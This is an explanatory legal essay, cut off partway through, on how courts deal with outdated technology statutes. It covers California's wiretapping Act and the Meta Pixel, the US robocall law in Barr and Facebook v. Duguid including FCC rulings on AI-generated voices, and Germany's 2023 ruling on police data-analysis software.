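# Court repair of outdated technology laws as a model for AI rules

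## How technology laws go out of date and what courts can do about it

Legislatures write technology laws to fit the technology of their day and the way people use it. The laws then stay in force, often for decades, while the technology and its uses change. The usual remedy is a new statute, which may come late or never. When a legislature does not update a law, judges face the question of whether a court should do it instead. They have faced this question in cases about cable television, e-mail and websites, and they now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

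California passed the California Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967 to stop people from tapping telephone lines. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California had to apply it to the Meta Pixel, code that website owners install and that sends Meta, the owner of Facebook, a record of what visitors do. A woman with anorexia had looked at a treatment centre's website, and the centre's advertisements began to reach her on Facebook the same day. She sued under a clause that forbids reading a message, or trying to learn its contents, while it is "in transit". Meta's copy of the data left about 0.2 seconds after her message to the website, and Meta could examine it only once it had arrived. The centre won on this claim, but the judge called the Act's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to update it. He conceded that the timing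 made a strange dividing line, since Meta does the same thing whether the data reaches it a second early or a second late.

Within a year the legislature amended a different clause of the Act and left the "in transit" clause unchanged. According to *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the governor signed Senate Bill 690 on 30 September 2026. The bill ends private lawsuits over websites and apps under the Act's rule on pen registers, devices that log where a communication goes but not its contents. Rijo's *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (2026) reports that suits under that rule had risen from about 600 to nearly 4,000 since February 2025.

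### What makes a law obsolete

Lawyers often call rules obsolete but seldom explain the word. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 works published between 1930 and 2024 that use it and found few definitions, each either too vague to apply or too narrow to cover the known cases. Comparing the cases gave a better definition, under which a rule is obsolete when it no longer mostly does what its makers wanted because the facts it assumed have changed. Salvador's own wording, which refers to "predominantly desirable social effects", also covers a rule that does exactly what its makers intended but has become a nuisance.

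Technology laws go out of date in four ways, sometimes several at once. First, people may obey a rule less. Copyright law still forbids copying, but the internet made copying easy and enforcement difficult. Second, people may obey a rule that no longer achieves its aim. US wiretapping law protected electronic messages only in transit, so a court found that the Secret Service had not breached it by seizing a computer and reading the e-mails stored there. Third, the rule's purpose may disappear. A Californian provision of 1872 presumed that a husband who lived with his wife, and was not impotent, was the father of her children. This spared families speculation about a question nobody could settle, but blood tests and then DNA tests later made it possible to settle. Fourth, a rule may still work as intended but start to do harm. An old doctrine of property law gave landowners the air above their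 land "up to the heavens", which would have let them forbid air traffic once aircraft existed, so US courts dropped it.

Court repair is harder than the airspace case suggests. Judges had made that doctrine, so they could abandon it without contradicting a legislature. They have less freedom to change a statute, because a legislature enacted it.

*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) defines obsolescence more narrowly, limiting it to rules whose premise no longer exists. It treats doubt about whether old words cover a new practice, and rules that cover too much or too little, as separate problems. By that definition, the wiretapping laws are probably not obsolete, because people still want private messages protected. The problem is that the wording is unclear or too narrow. The label matters less than what courts can do about each problem. A court can halt a harmful rule or narrow one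 that covers too much. It has fewer ways to extend a rule that covers too little, and it can do almost nothing about a rule that people ignore.

Whether a rule is obsolete also depends on what it is for, and people disagree about that. *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a family solar-panel firm that faced a claim of more than $35,000 over its website. Business owners called such suits a shakedown, and Meta, Google and Amazon backed a bill to curb them. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups opposed the bill, warning that it took away individuals' right to sue and left enforcement to an attorney general with too few resources. Facts about how tracking code works will not settle this disagreement over the purpose of a privacy law.

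### The pacing problem

Most recent writing on obsolescence is about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures can make or revise law. Salvador finds three explanations in the literature: technological change is hard to understand, hard to predict and accelerating, so lawmakers decide slowly and rely on forecasts that soon fail. The European Union had this problem while it was still drafting its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, which had taken Facebook four and a half years. Finnegan (2024), in *The Technology Canon*, adds a cause specific to the US Congress, where gridlock pushes legislation into enormous omnibus bills that no committee refines and that lawmakers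 may not revisit for a decade.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change demands similarly rapid lawmaking, and argues that the future needs protection from law more than law needs protection from the future. California's wiretapping Act is also a poor example of technology outpacing lawmakers. The District Court noted that the legislature had never adapted the disputed section to the digital age in over four decades, which looks more like neglect than an inability to keep up.

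### Six things a court can do

Suppose that a country passed this Act in 2016, when chatbots mostly answered questions about parcels and opening hours:

> Whoever offers a chatbot to the public must keep every conversation for two years. The police may read the stored conversations at any time.

Ten years later people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their marriages. The country's constitution protects private communications, and a user asks a court to hold the Act invalid. The court has six options, ranging roughly from the smallest change in the law to the largest.

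| What the court does | The Act as it then operates | What changes for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to act | "Whoever offers a chatbot to the public must keep every conversation for two years. The police may read the stored conversations at any time." | Nothing |
| Reads down | The same two sentences, but "at any time" now means "at any hour of the day, once a judge has issued a warrant" | The police need a warrant |
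| Severs | "Whoever offers a chatbot to the public must keep every conversation for two years." | The company still stores everything, and the Act gives the police no power to read it |
| Strikes | No sentence has any force | The company need not store anything |
| Suspends invalidity | Both original sentences for twelve months, then none, unless parliament has passed a replacement | Nothing for up to a year |
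| Writes an interim rule | "Until parliament passes a new law, whoever offers a chatbot must delete every conversation after thirty days. The police may read one only with a judge's warrant." | Shorter storage, and a warrant |

A court that declines to act applies the old text or decides the case on some other ground. In 1974 the US Supreme Court refused to extend a copyright law more than 50 years old to cable television and left the matter to Congress, which overturned the result within two years. Finnegan calls that response unusually quick and suspects that the money at stake in copyright helped. Waiting does not always work so well. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Court had its first chance to interpret Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from many lawsuits, but it decided the case on other grounds and left the uncertainty unresolved.

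Reading down keeps a provision's text but gives it a narrower meaning so that it is valid. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 52(1) of the Constitution Act, 1982* sets out the detailed rules Canadian courts have developed for this. A judge first looks for a constitutional meaning that the words can plausibly bear, without inventing an ambiguity. "At any time" barely passes that test. If the Act had added "without a warrant", the judge could still have declared the Act ineffective to that extent. The Californian ruling closely resembles reading down but differs from it because nobody had shown the wiretapping Act to be invalid. The Californian judge chose the narrower meaning because the Act carries criminal penalties, and courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in favour of the accused.

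In severance, a court removes the invalid part of a law and leaves the rest in force. This can be intrusive, because the rest may no longer serve its purpose. The storage duty in the invented Act presumably existed for the benefit of the police, so without the second sentence, companies would have to store intimate records for no one's use. Canadian courts therefore ask whether they can fairly assume that the legislature would have passed what remains; US courts apply their own severability test. Removing words can also extend a law's reach if those words were a limit or an exception.

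Striking down a law disables a whole provision or the whole law, usually because no narrower remedy would work, but it doesn't delete the text. In Canada, the text remains in the statute without legal force. In the United States, as Karsteter (2025) explains, a ruling of unconstitutionality also stops enforcement and leaves repeal to the legislature, which often never acts. An unrepealed provision can become enforceable again if the law or the politics change.

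Suspended invalidity means that a court finds a provision unconstitutional but leaves it in force until a deadline, so that the legislature can replace it. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. G* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a sex offender registry. Some convicted offenders could be removed from it, but people found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder never could, even after a review board had discharged them absolutely. The Court upheld an order that gave the province twelve months to fix the law and immediately removed G, who had sued, from the registry. It also made suspensions harder to get by requiring governments to show that a compelling public interest makes one necessary. Suspension is below striking in the table because the court finds the whole Act unconstitutional and also sets parliament a deadline. Over the first year alone, suspension changes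 less than a warrant requirement would.

An interim judicial rule is a rule that a court writes to apply until the legislature passes a new one. In the example, a judge picked the figure of thirty days, which is in neither the Act nor the constitution. Sixty days might have been equally constitutional. Canadian doctrine discourages this kind of step, on the view that courts are poorly suited to making "ad hoc choices from a variety of options".

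### Why age alone is not enough

The user in the example could rely on a constitutional right. Without one, the court would in many countries have had to apply the Act, however outdated it was. Some legal systems let a law lapse through long disuse, a doctrine called desuetude. Suber, in *Amendment by Desuetude*, finds it common in the civil-law countries of Europe and present in Scotland, but absent from England and, officially, from the United States. Johnson (2022), in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, describes one result, which is that American criminal codes are full of offences that people openly commit and the authorities stopped enforcing long ago. American courts decline to void these offences because of concern for the separation of powers, according to Pepperdine Law's summary of the article. In 1982 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that American courts update old statutes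 much as they update their own precedents, but they never fully adopted his proposal.

Courts can still consider whether a law is outdated when it affects a right. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court struck down a state ban on sex between people of the same sex. *What Did Lawrence Hold* (2003) interprets the decision to mean that the government may not use a criminal law against citizens when the law affects certain interests and a record of non-enforcement shows that the moral judgment behind it has become outdated.

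Desuetude would do little for outdated technology laws, because they rarely fall into disuse. Johnson observes that outdated laws outside the criminal field tend to survive because litigants keep using them. For example, litigants have used such laws in nearly 4,000 lawsuits over website tracking.

To repair an outdated law, a court usually needs a constitution or other higher law that the provision breaches, and someone with standing to challenge it. In Canada, litigants can generally invoke only their own rights, although anyone facing a criminal charge may challenge the law they are charged under, and courts hear some cases brought in the public interest. US federal courts require an actual injury. The District Court let Doe sue because her browsing revealed a probable search for eating-disorder treatment, but said that someone shopping for a football jersey might not have had standing.

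Court repairs therefore depend on who gets hurt and sues, but a statute's most outdated words may hurt nobody in particular. If many people now use AI agents that book travel and move money with hardly any conversation, the invented Act probably doesn't cover those agents, because it refers to "chatbots" and "conversations". This wording may be the most outdated part of the Act, but none of the six rulings addresses it because the gap violates no one's rights.

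### Other methods, and two tests

When legislatures write a law, they can also prepare for it to go out of date. They can use technology-neutral drafting, which describes functions or effects instead of naming devices. They can add a sunset clause, which ends all or part of the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. They can also delegate rulemaking, giving an executive body or agency the power to make and change rules.

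Court repair can be compared with these methods on adaptiveness and legitimacy. Adaptiveness is how soon, how accurately and how widely a rule changes once its factual basis has changed. The Californian ruling does poorly on all three counts because it came decades after the web did, the judge reached it "without a great deal of confidence", and it binds no other judge. Legitimacy is whether the body that changed the rule had the authority to do so, and whether anyone can hold it to account. Judges routinely interpret ambiguous statutes, but Californians cannot vote a federal judge out. Their check is legislative override, a new statute that reverses or replaces a court's decision about an earlier one. The legislature had the chance to override the ruling with Senate Bill 690 but did not.

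## The US robocall law: removing an exception, leaving an old definition

The US Supreme Court has twice ruled on a law about automated phone calls that contains a badly outdated definition. In 2020 it struck down a different, much newer part of the law. In 2021 it considered the outdated definition and left the wording unchanged.

### A ban written for the machines of 1991

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) in 1991, after telemarketers began using equipment that dialled numbers automatically and played a message to whoever answered. More than 300,000 solicitors were calling over 18 million Americans a day, according to the judgment on FindLaw. The Act forbids calls to mobile phones "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice", except in an emergency or with the prior consent of the person called. People who receive illegal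 calls can sue for up to $1,500 per violation, so the total in a class action can be large. The states and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, can also enforce the ban.

Either the dialing machine or the voice on the call can therefore trigger the ban. Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) quotes the Act's definition of the machine, usually known as an autodialer. It is equipment that can "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and that can also dial those numbers. This describes a machine that has no customer list and instead calls numbers it makes up or runs through in order. A company today is more likely to dial from a database of people it wants to reach.

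The Act also dates from a time when many mobile users paid for each call they received, so robocalls were an expense as well as a nuisance. By 2020 many paid a flat monthly fee and had tools to screen or block unwanted calls, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out when the Act reached the Supreme Court.

### Striking the exception and keeping the ban

The case that took the robocall law to the Supreme Court concerned an exception for debt collection, not the dialling machine or the phone bill. In 2015 Congress had used a budget act to allow robocalls made only to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Private debt collectors could use the exception too, and the government guaranteed more than $150 billion in private student loans alone.

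The American Association of Political Consultants and three other organisations wanted to make robocalls to discuss candidates, raise money and get out the vote. They argued that Congress could not allow debt collectors to make robocalls while forbidding campaigners from doing so. They wanted the whole ban struck down, not extended to debt collectors. A district court upheld the law. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held the exception unconstitutional and removed it, leaving the ban in place. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

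In the US Supreme Court's *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six of the nine Justices found that the robocall law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's lead opinion explained that the law allowed robocalls asking people to pay a government debt but banned those asking for campaign donations, so a call's legality depended on what the caller said. Such a law must pass "strict scrutiny", meaning that the government needs a compelling reason for it, and the government conceded that it had no sufficient reason for this distinction. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reached the same conclusion under a milder test. Justice Neil Gorsuch went further and concluded that the robocall ban itself was unconstitutional.

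Seven Justices then agreed to sever the exception and leave the ban in force. Three of them, Stephen Breyer, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, thought the exception valid and voted to sever it only because a majority had decided otherwise. Gorsuch and Justice Clarence Thomas found a violation but opposed severance. Only two colleagues supported Kavanaugh's full reasoning on severance, although four more accepted the result. Shanor observed in *Fractured court rules in favor of political consultants in First Amendment challenge* that the consultants had won the constitutional argument but not the outcome they sought.

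### How the Court decides what to sever

In some older American cases, courts asked, much as Canadian courts do, whether the legislature would have passed the rest of the law without the invalid part. Kavanaugh thought this question was usually unhelpful, because judges cannot know what a past Congress would have wanted in a situation it never considered, so his test begins with the text of the law.

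Congress sometimes states in a law whether the rest should survive if one part proves invalid. A court looks for such a clause and follows it unless the circumstances are extraordinary. The Communications Act, which includes the TCPA, has had a severability clause since 1934 that keeps "the remainder of the chapter" in effect if any provision is invalid. The plaintiffs objected that Congress had written those words 57 years before the robocall ban and 81 years before the exception. Kavanaugh replied that the clause applied to the whole chapter, including provisions Congress added later.

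If a statute has no clause on severability, the court presumes that it can sever the invalid provision. Kavanaugh traced this presumption to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Court disregarded part of one section of the Judiciary Act of 1789 and left the rest alone. He defended it as a limit on judges, who would otherwise have to choose, with little to guide them, between striking the section, the chapter and the entire statute. In this case they might even have had to consider striking the 2015 budget act instead of the 1991 ban.

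The court must also check that the rest of the law can work alone. It usually can, and the robocall ban had worked alone for more than twenty years before Congress added the exception. Earlier cases about invalid amendments also supported removing only the invalid part. In 1929, the Court removed an amendment that excused certain corporations from proving "public necessity" when they applied for a licence to run a cotton gin, and the original Oklahoma law continued to apply to everyone.

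None of these steps requires a court to ask whether the surviving rule still suits the facts, and a law can be fully operative even if it is decades out of date.

The plaintiffs raised a similar question before the Court turned to severance. They argued that by letting debt collectors make robocalls, Congress had shown that it no longer cared much about phone users' privacy, so the original ban had lost its justification. Gorsuch agreed. He reasoned that privacy was the only interest left to defend the ban once the cost of receiving a call had largely disappeared, and that the government could hardly call that interest compelling while it permitted huge numbers of the calls people seemed to hate most. Kavanaugh answered that the exception covered only a fraction of all robocalls and that the ban still prevented tens of millions of calls a day. Kavanaugh has the stronger argument about obsolescence.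 The federal government received 3.7 million complaints about robocalls in 2019, which suggests that the ban still had its main purpose even though one of the facts behind it had changed.

### Extending a restriction or lifting it

A court can fix unequal treatment by extending a restriction to those who were exempt or by lifting it from everyone. Kavanaugh chose to extend the robocall ban to the debt collectors, as the Court generally does when it severs a discriminatory exception. He acknowledged that this would sometimes be wrong, for instance when people had no fair notice of the new burden or when it was hard to tell a law's rule from its exception.

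Gorsuch objected that the plaintiffs had fought for years, won, and received "no relief at all". They had asked for a right to speak, not a right to stop others from speaking. Debt collectors, who had built businesses on a permission from Congress and had taken no part in the case, lost that permission without a hearing. He also denied that the Court could base its remedy on equal protection cases. Equal treatment can leave everyone better off or worse off, but the First Amendment, he wrote, always weighs against restrictions on speech, and this decision had let nobody speak more freely. He would only have barred the government from enforcing the ban against these plaintiffs. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, also found it ironic that the Court had widened a restriction on speech by striking down a provision.

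Kavanaugh replied that the injury in the case was unequal treatment, and severance had ended it. People outside a suit often lose something when a court equalizes treatment by extending a burden. After a husband successfully challenged Alabama's alimony law, which burdened only men, a state court extended the obligation to women. Since an even-handed ban on robocalls would be constitutional, extending it to debt collectors did not violate their rights. Kavanaugh also rejected the claim that Gorsuch's remedy was the more modest one. Other callers would rely on the precedent to obtain the same protection, until in practice anyone could robocall a mobile phone. That would affect tens of millions of people who were also outside the suit.

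The plaintiffs also warned that nobody would challenge an unfair exception if winning would only remove it. Kavanaugh thought competitors would. That may be true in commerce, where a rival's exemption costs a business money, but it is less convincing for a political campaign, which gains nothing when a student-loan collector has to stop calling.

On legitimacy, both remedies override a choice by Congress. Gorsuch's would probably have undone the 1991 ban, while the Court's undid the much narrower 2015 exception. But severing the exception also returned the law to an older version. Gorsuch suggested that Congress had perhaps relaxed the ban because phones and phone plans had changed. If so, the Court removed the one recent attempt to update the law. Breyer's account of the exception makes this unlikely. The president's budget office had recommended it as a way to collect public debts quickly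 at a time of fiscal constraint, so it looks like a revenue measure.

### Calls made between 2015 and 2020

The decision left open what the law had been for the previous five years. If the ban was unconstitutional while it contained the exception, perhaps it had bound nobody. Kavanaugh tried to settle this in a footnote. He wrote that no one should be liable for robocalls made to collect government debts before the final judgment, but that everyone else who had broken the ban remained liable. Gorsuch pointed out that forgiving only the debt collectors would repeat, for those five years, the discrimination the Court had just condemned.

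Companies facing robocall suits took up the argument. In *Creasy v. Charter Communications* (2020), a federal district court in Louisiana accepted it and dismissed claims about calls from that period, reasoning that severance in 2020 could not make the ban valid for calls made while it was invalid. The Sixth Circuit appeals court disagreed in *Lindenbaum v. Realgy* (2021), holding that the exception had been void since Congress enacted it, so the ban had always been valid. Debt collectors might still escape liability because they had lacked fair notice, but that defence would rest on their reliance on the statute and would not make the ban discriminatory. The older cases that Kavanaugh cited support this reading, because they treat an unconstitutional amendment as a "nullity" with no effect on the original law.

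When a legislature repeals an exception, it normally changes the law only for the future, but when a court severs one, the change can also reach the past. Here, callers and consumers had to litigate for another year to learn which rule had applied to calls already made.

### *Facebook v. Duguid* and the old definition

Nine months after *Barr*, the Court decided a case about the autodialer definition itself. Noah Duguid received text messages from Facebook about logins to an account linked to his phone number. He had never had a Facebook account, and he could not get the messages to stop. He sued, alleging that Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically. Facebook answered that its system did not use a random or sequential number generator.

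The dispute was over whether the phrase about number generators modified only the verb "produce" or "store" as well. Duguid could win only on the first reading, under which any equipment that stored and dialled numbers was an autodialer. The Ninth Circuit took that wider view, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed its decision. Sotomayor, writing for the Court, held that a modifier at the end of a list ordinarily applies to the whole list, and that the comma before this one confirmed it. The narrower meaning also fitted the harms Congress had been worried about, such as machines ringing emergency lines at random or tying up all the consecutively numbered lines of one organisation. Duguid's reading would have covered virtually every modern mobile phone, since they all store and dial numbers. In a passage that Law & Crime quotes, Sotomayor wrote that Congress had meant to use a "scalpel"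 and that this reading would be a "chainsaw".

Duguid also argued that number generators were a "senescent technology" and that a definition confined to them would soon be useless. The Court did not dispute the prediction, but according to the official summary of the decision, it made no difference because "this Court cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology". Shanor also described the technology as obsolescent in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. VOA reported that the decision prompted calls for Congress to modernise the Act, and two Democratic lawmakers complained that companies could now send people unwanted calls and texts around the clock.

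Still, the refusal is easier to defend than it may appear, because neither reading of the definition was an accurate update. One covered hardly any equipment still in use, and the other covered ordinary smartphones. Congress could write something in between, such as a rule for businesses that dial in bulk from stored lists, but the Court could only choose between meanings that the existing words could support.

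In *Barr*, the Court could remove part of the law because it found a constitutional violation, but the violation lay in an amendment less than five years old. Severing that amendment left the outdated definition in place. *Duguid* concerned that definition, which was by then 30 years old, but there was no constitutional violation that would have allowed the Court to remove it. After both decisions, the ban applied to more callers than before but to fewer of the machines they used.

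### AI voices and the other half of the ban

The ban's second trigger, "an artificial or prerecorded voice", is much less outdated than the autodialer definition. It describes what a person hears on answering the phone rather than how the equipment works, so it is nearly technology-neutral. A caller whose system falls outside the autodialer definition still needs consent if the call uses such a voice.

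In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary and save their votes for the general election. The FCC responded with a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how it understands existing law. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), was adopted on 2 February and released on 8 February. It placed AI-generated voices under the old ban. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) quotes the ruling's statement that the restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices". They apply even when a live agent controls the voice and makes it seem that the agent is speaking.

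The FCC (2024) announced in a news release that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. JD Supra pointed out that this was an overstatement, because callers may use such voices if they have the consent the Act already required. The FCC settled the question within three months of opening its inquiry into AI calls in November 2023, and the ruling took effect immediately. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reports that the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls was later acquitted of criminal voter suppression but faced fines and civil damages linked to federal law.

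Later in 2024, in a proposed rule with the same title (2024), the agency suggested that callers disclose at the start of a call that they are using AI. It also drafted a definition of "AI-generated call" that mentions large language models by name, but asked whether it needed one, given that the statute already covered artificial voices. Listing current techniques in the definition could leave the rule with the same weakness as the autodialer definition.

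### Whether courts must follow the FCC

The value of a ruling like the one on AI voices depends partly on whether judges have to accept it. Under the Hobbs Act, anyone who wants to challenge most FCC orders must go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025) explains. It was less clear whether courts hearing later TCPA lawsuits had to accept the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA when the outcome depended on it.

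*McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) concerned unsolicited fax advertisements, which the TCPA also restricts. Some recipients used traditional fax machines and others used online fax services. The FCC had decided that the Act protected only those with traditional machines, according to Public Citizen's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp*, and the lower courts treated that decision as binding. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that it was not. District courts must interpret the statute themselves while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025). Kagan argued in a dissent, quoted in Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts*, that people who had passed up the early chance to challenge the FCC's decision could not contest it later.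 The ruling came a year after *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes.

The ruling on AI voices therefore remains in effect, but a district judge in a private lawsuit doesn't have to follow it. A judge would have some difficulty finding that a synthetic voice is not "artificial", but could more easily reject the conditions the FCC has attached to "consent". The FCC's regulations require written consent for telemarketing with a prerecorded voice, whereas the Act requires only "prior express consent". The Fifth Circuit relied on the Act and accepted oral consent, according to Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*. That court's decisions bind federal judges in Texas, where a proposed class action of July 2026 accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of using AI-generated calls to find clients, as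 Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports.

Other appeals courts have been interpreting the Act's older terms one at a time. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that text messages are "calls", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026) describes. But it rejected a claim against the Republican National Committee over a text with a video attached, because the recipient had to press play to hear the recorded voice. The restriction applies only when a call begins with such a voice, according to Backman and Taub's *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (2026). By that logic, a campaign could probably text people a video containing a cloned voice. In July the Seventh Circuit decided that a text is not a "telephone call" under a separate provision, which lets people sue over breaches of the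 do-not-call rules, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026).

The FCC has meanwhile kept changing its own rules. On 1 October 2026 it released an order that lets callers name a single way for people to withdraw consent. Previously, callers had to honour any reasonable method. The change took effect on 25 November, according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The order also replaced a broader opt-out requirement that was due to start in January 2027.

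Political callers have also asked the FCC for what they failed to get in *Barr*. The Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, petitioned the agency to let political organisations call mobile phones with prerecorded or AI-generated voices without prior consent. Recipients could opt out, and no one would get more than three calls in 30 days. Swenson reports that the group calls the present rules outdated and notes that such calls to landlines are already legal. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

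Congress provided for one of the changes Gorsuch described. The Act lets the FCC exempt calls to mobile phones if the recipient is not charged, subject to conditions that protect privacy. But an exemption for political calls alone would again make a robocall's legality depend on its subject, the defect six Justices found in the exception for government debts.

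## German police data analysis: an unconstitutional law left in force under conditions

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held a central part of each of two police laws, one from Hesse and one from Hamburg, unconstitutional. Both laws were less than five years old, whereas the American definition of an autodialer took about thirty years to fall behind the equipment in use. The German laws set so few limits that each future improvement in software would give the police more power without another vote. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void at once but let Hesse's remain in force until 30 September 2023 under conditions that the Court wrote itself.

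### What the software did

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data-analysis platform made by the US company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The Hessian police kept their records in separate systems, each with its own users and rules. The platform combined these records so that officers could search them all at once for connections between people, groups, objects and events. In 2018 the state parliament gave it a legal basis in section 25a of the state's police act. The drafters argued that the police were missing signs of imminent crimes because information was not shared between systems, and cited a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU.

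Officials described the platform's everyday use at the hearing for the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023). It automatically took data from three police databases and also drew on phone records, the contents of seized phones and messages between police stations. One of the databases was the case management system, which holds complaints, reports and memos, including those on traffic accidents. The platform's data therefore included witnesses, people who had reported a crime and people who had merely been in a collision. The interior ministry told the Court that nobody in this data was "uninvolved" in the police sense, since anyone with an entry in the system was by definition involved. About 2,100 people had access and used the platform in roughly 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent serious crimes and 2,000 to avert a danger.

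Hamburg copied most of the Hessian provision in 2019, but its police had never used it. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), which brings civil-rights cases, and other groups lodged complaints against both laws, as GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* explains.

The Court examined only the power to analyse data to prevent crimes, because the complainants had not properly substantiated their other objections. It did not review the power to analyse data to avert dangers, or decide whether the laws' procedural safeguards were adequate for AI.

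### How the required danger rises with the intrusion

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects informational self-determination, the Court's term for a person's right to control the use of their personal data. The usual protection against the reuse of police files is purpose limitation, which requires police who have lawfully collected data for one task to have a further legal justification for using it in another. The Court observed that this principle dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, so police could learn only as much as they had the capacity to work through. Analysis software is designed to remove that limit. It can produce profiles of someone's movements, habits and contacts that no manual search would yield, and it can direct suspicion at people who have done nothing to attract it. The Court therefore required a separate justification for the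 analysis itself, as it had begun to do in a 2020 case on the federal counter-terrorism database.

The most outdated rule in the case was thus the Court's own rule of purpose limitation. The Court could revise it much as American judges had revised the airspace doctrine, although this revision restricted what legislatures could do.

How strong the justification must be depends on how far the statute lets the police go:

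| What the statute allows | What the police need before they start |
|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, such as detailed profiles or a high risk that uninvolved people become suspects | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty, the security of the state or something of similar weight |
| Less serious intrusion, because the statute narrows the data and the methods | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or weaker signs of danger to something of the highest weight |
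| Nothing that officers could not have found by slower manual work, or only a search for dangerous places | Possibly no more than purpose limitation already requires |

A danger is "identifiable" when specific facts show what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and that particular people will be involved. The police do not yet need to know exactly how the harm would happen. General experience, such as knowing that burglars tend to reoffend, is not enough.

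How serious the intrusion is depends on both the data and the method. It is more serious if the data includes victims and witnesses, biometric data or material from the intelligence services, and less serious if officers must add files by hand or if only a few trained people have access. Searching for a known person's name is the least intrusive method. An open search for statistical anomalies, without any initial suspicion, is more intrusive. Software that rates how dangerous an individual is ranks among the most intrusive methods.

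The Court was particularly concerned about self-learning systems. They can refine the profiles that police officers use, or create new ones, until nobody can trace how a result came about. Errors and discrimination then become hard to find, and a private or foreign supplier might be able to manipulate the data unnoticed. The Court cited a 2022 case on air passenger data in which the EU Court of Justice had limited such systems. Under the German Court's ruling, police may use them, but only with special procedural safeguards. A statute that allows analysis before there is any identifiable danger must expressly exclude self-learning systems.

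The laws in Hesse and Hamburg belonged in the top row of the table because they limited neither the data nor the methods. Yet they did not require an identifiable danger. Police could run an analysis in any "justified individual case" if it was necessary to prevent an offence on a long list, which included some acts that only prepare for another crime.

### Why actual police practice could not save the laws

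The state governments answered that the police did much less than the wording allowed. In Hesse, officers analysed data only if someone had already committed a listed crime, or facts suggested someone had, and similar crimes seemed likely to follow. The governments also argued that unlimited analysis was not technically possible, a claim the Court declined to investigate. It held that the seriousness of an intrusion depends on what is "legally possible" under the text, including uses that require further technical development, so legislatures that want narrower powers must write them into the law.

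Hamburg's legislature had replaced the term "data analysis" with "data interpretation", mainly to show that it did not mean intelligent or self-learning algorithms, but the Court found no significant difference between the two terms. The Court also considered interpreting the Hamburg power narrowly, because another section of the same act allowed the processing of personal data to prevent crimes only if facts suggested that the person would commit one. But the legislature had meant the analysis power to be exempt from that section, and the Court would not contradict this choice.

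The relevant fact was the modest ability of police software in 2018, not the age of the laws, and the Court acted before that ability changed. Nobody had to wait for an abuse or prove what a secret, privately owned system could do. However, a court that reviews possible uses may take away a power because of a use the police never intended.

The approach also shows a risk of technology-neutral drafting. Section 25a described functions, such as finding connections and sorting out unimportant information, without naming a product or technique. Its constitutional defect was that the wording would have covered any new method, which is also why it could hardly have gone out of date.

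### The older duty to monitor and correct

German constitutional law already covered technology that changes after a law is passed. In the 1970s, opponents of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar challenged its licence. An administrative court doubted that the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 could authorise a type of reactor with such far-reaching consequences and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

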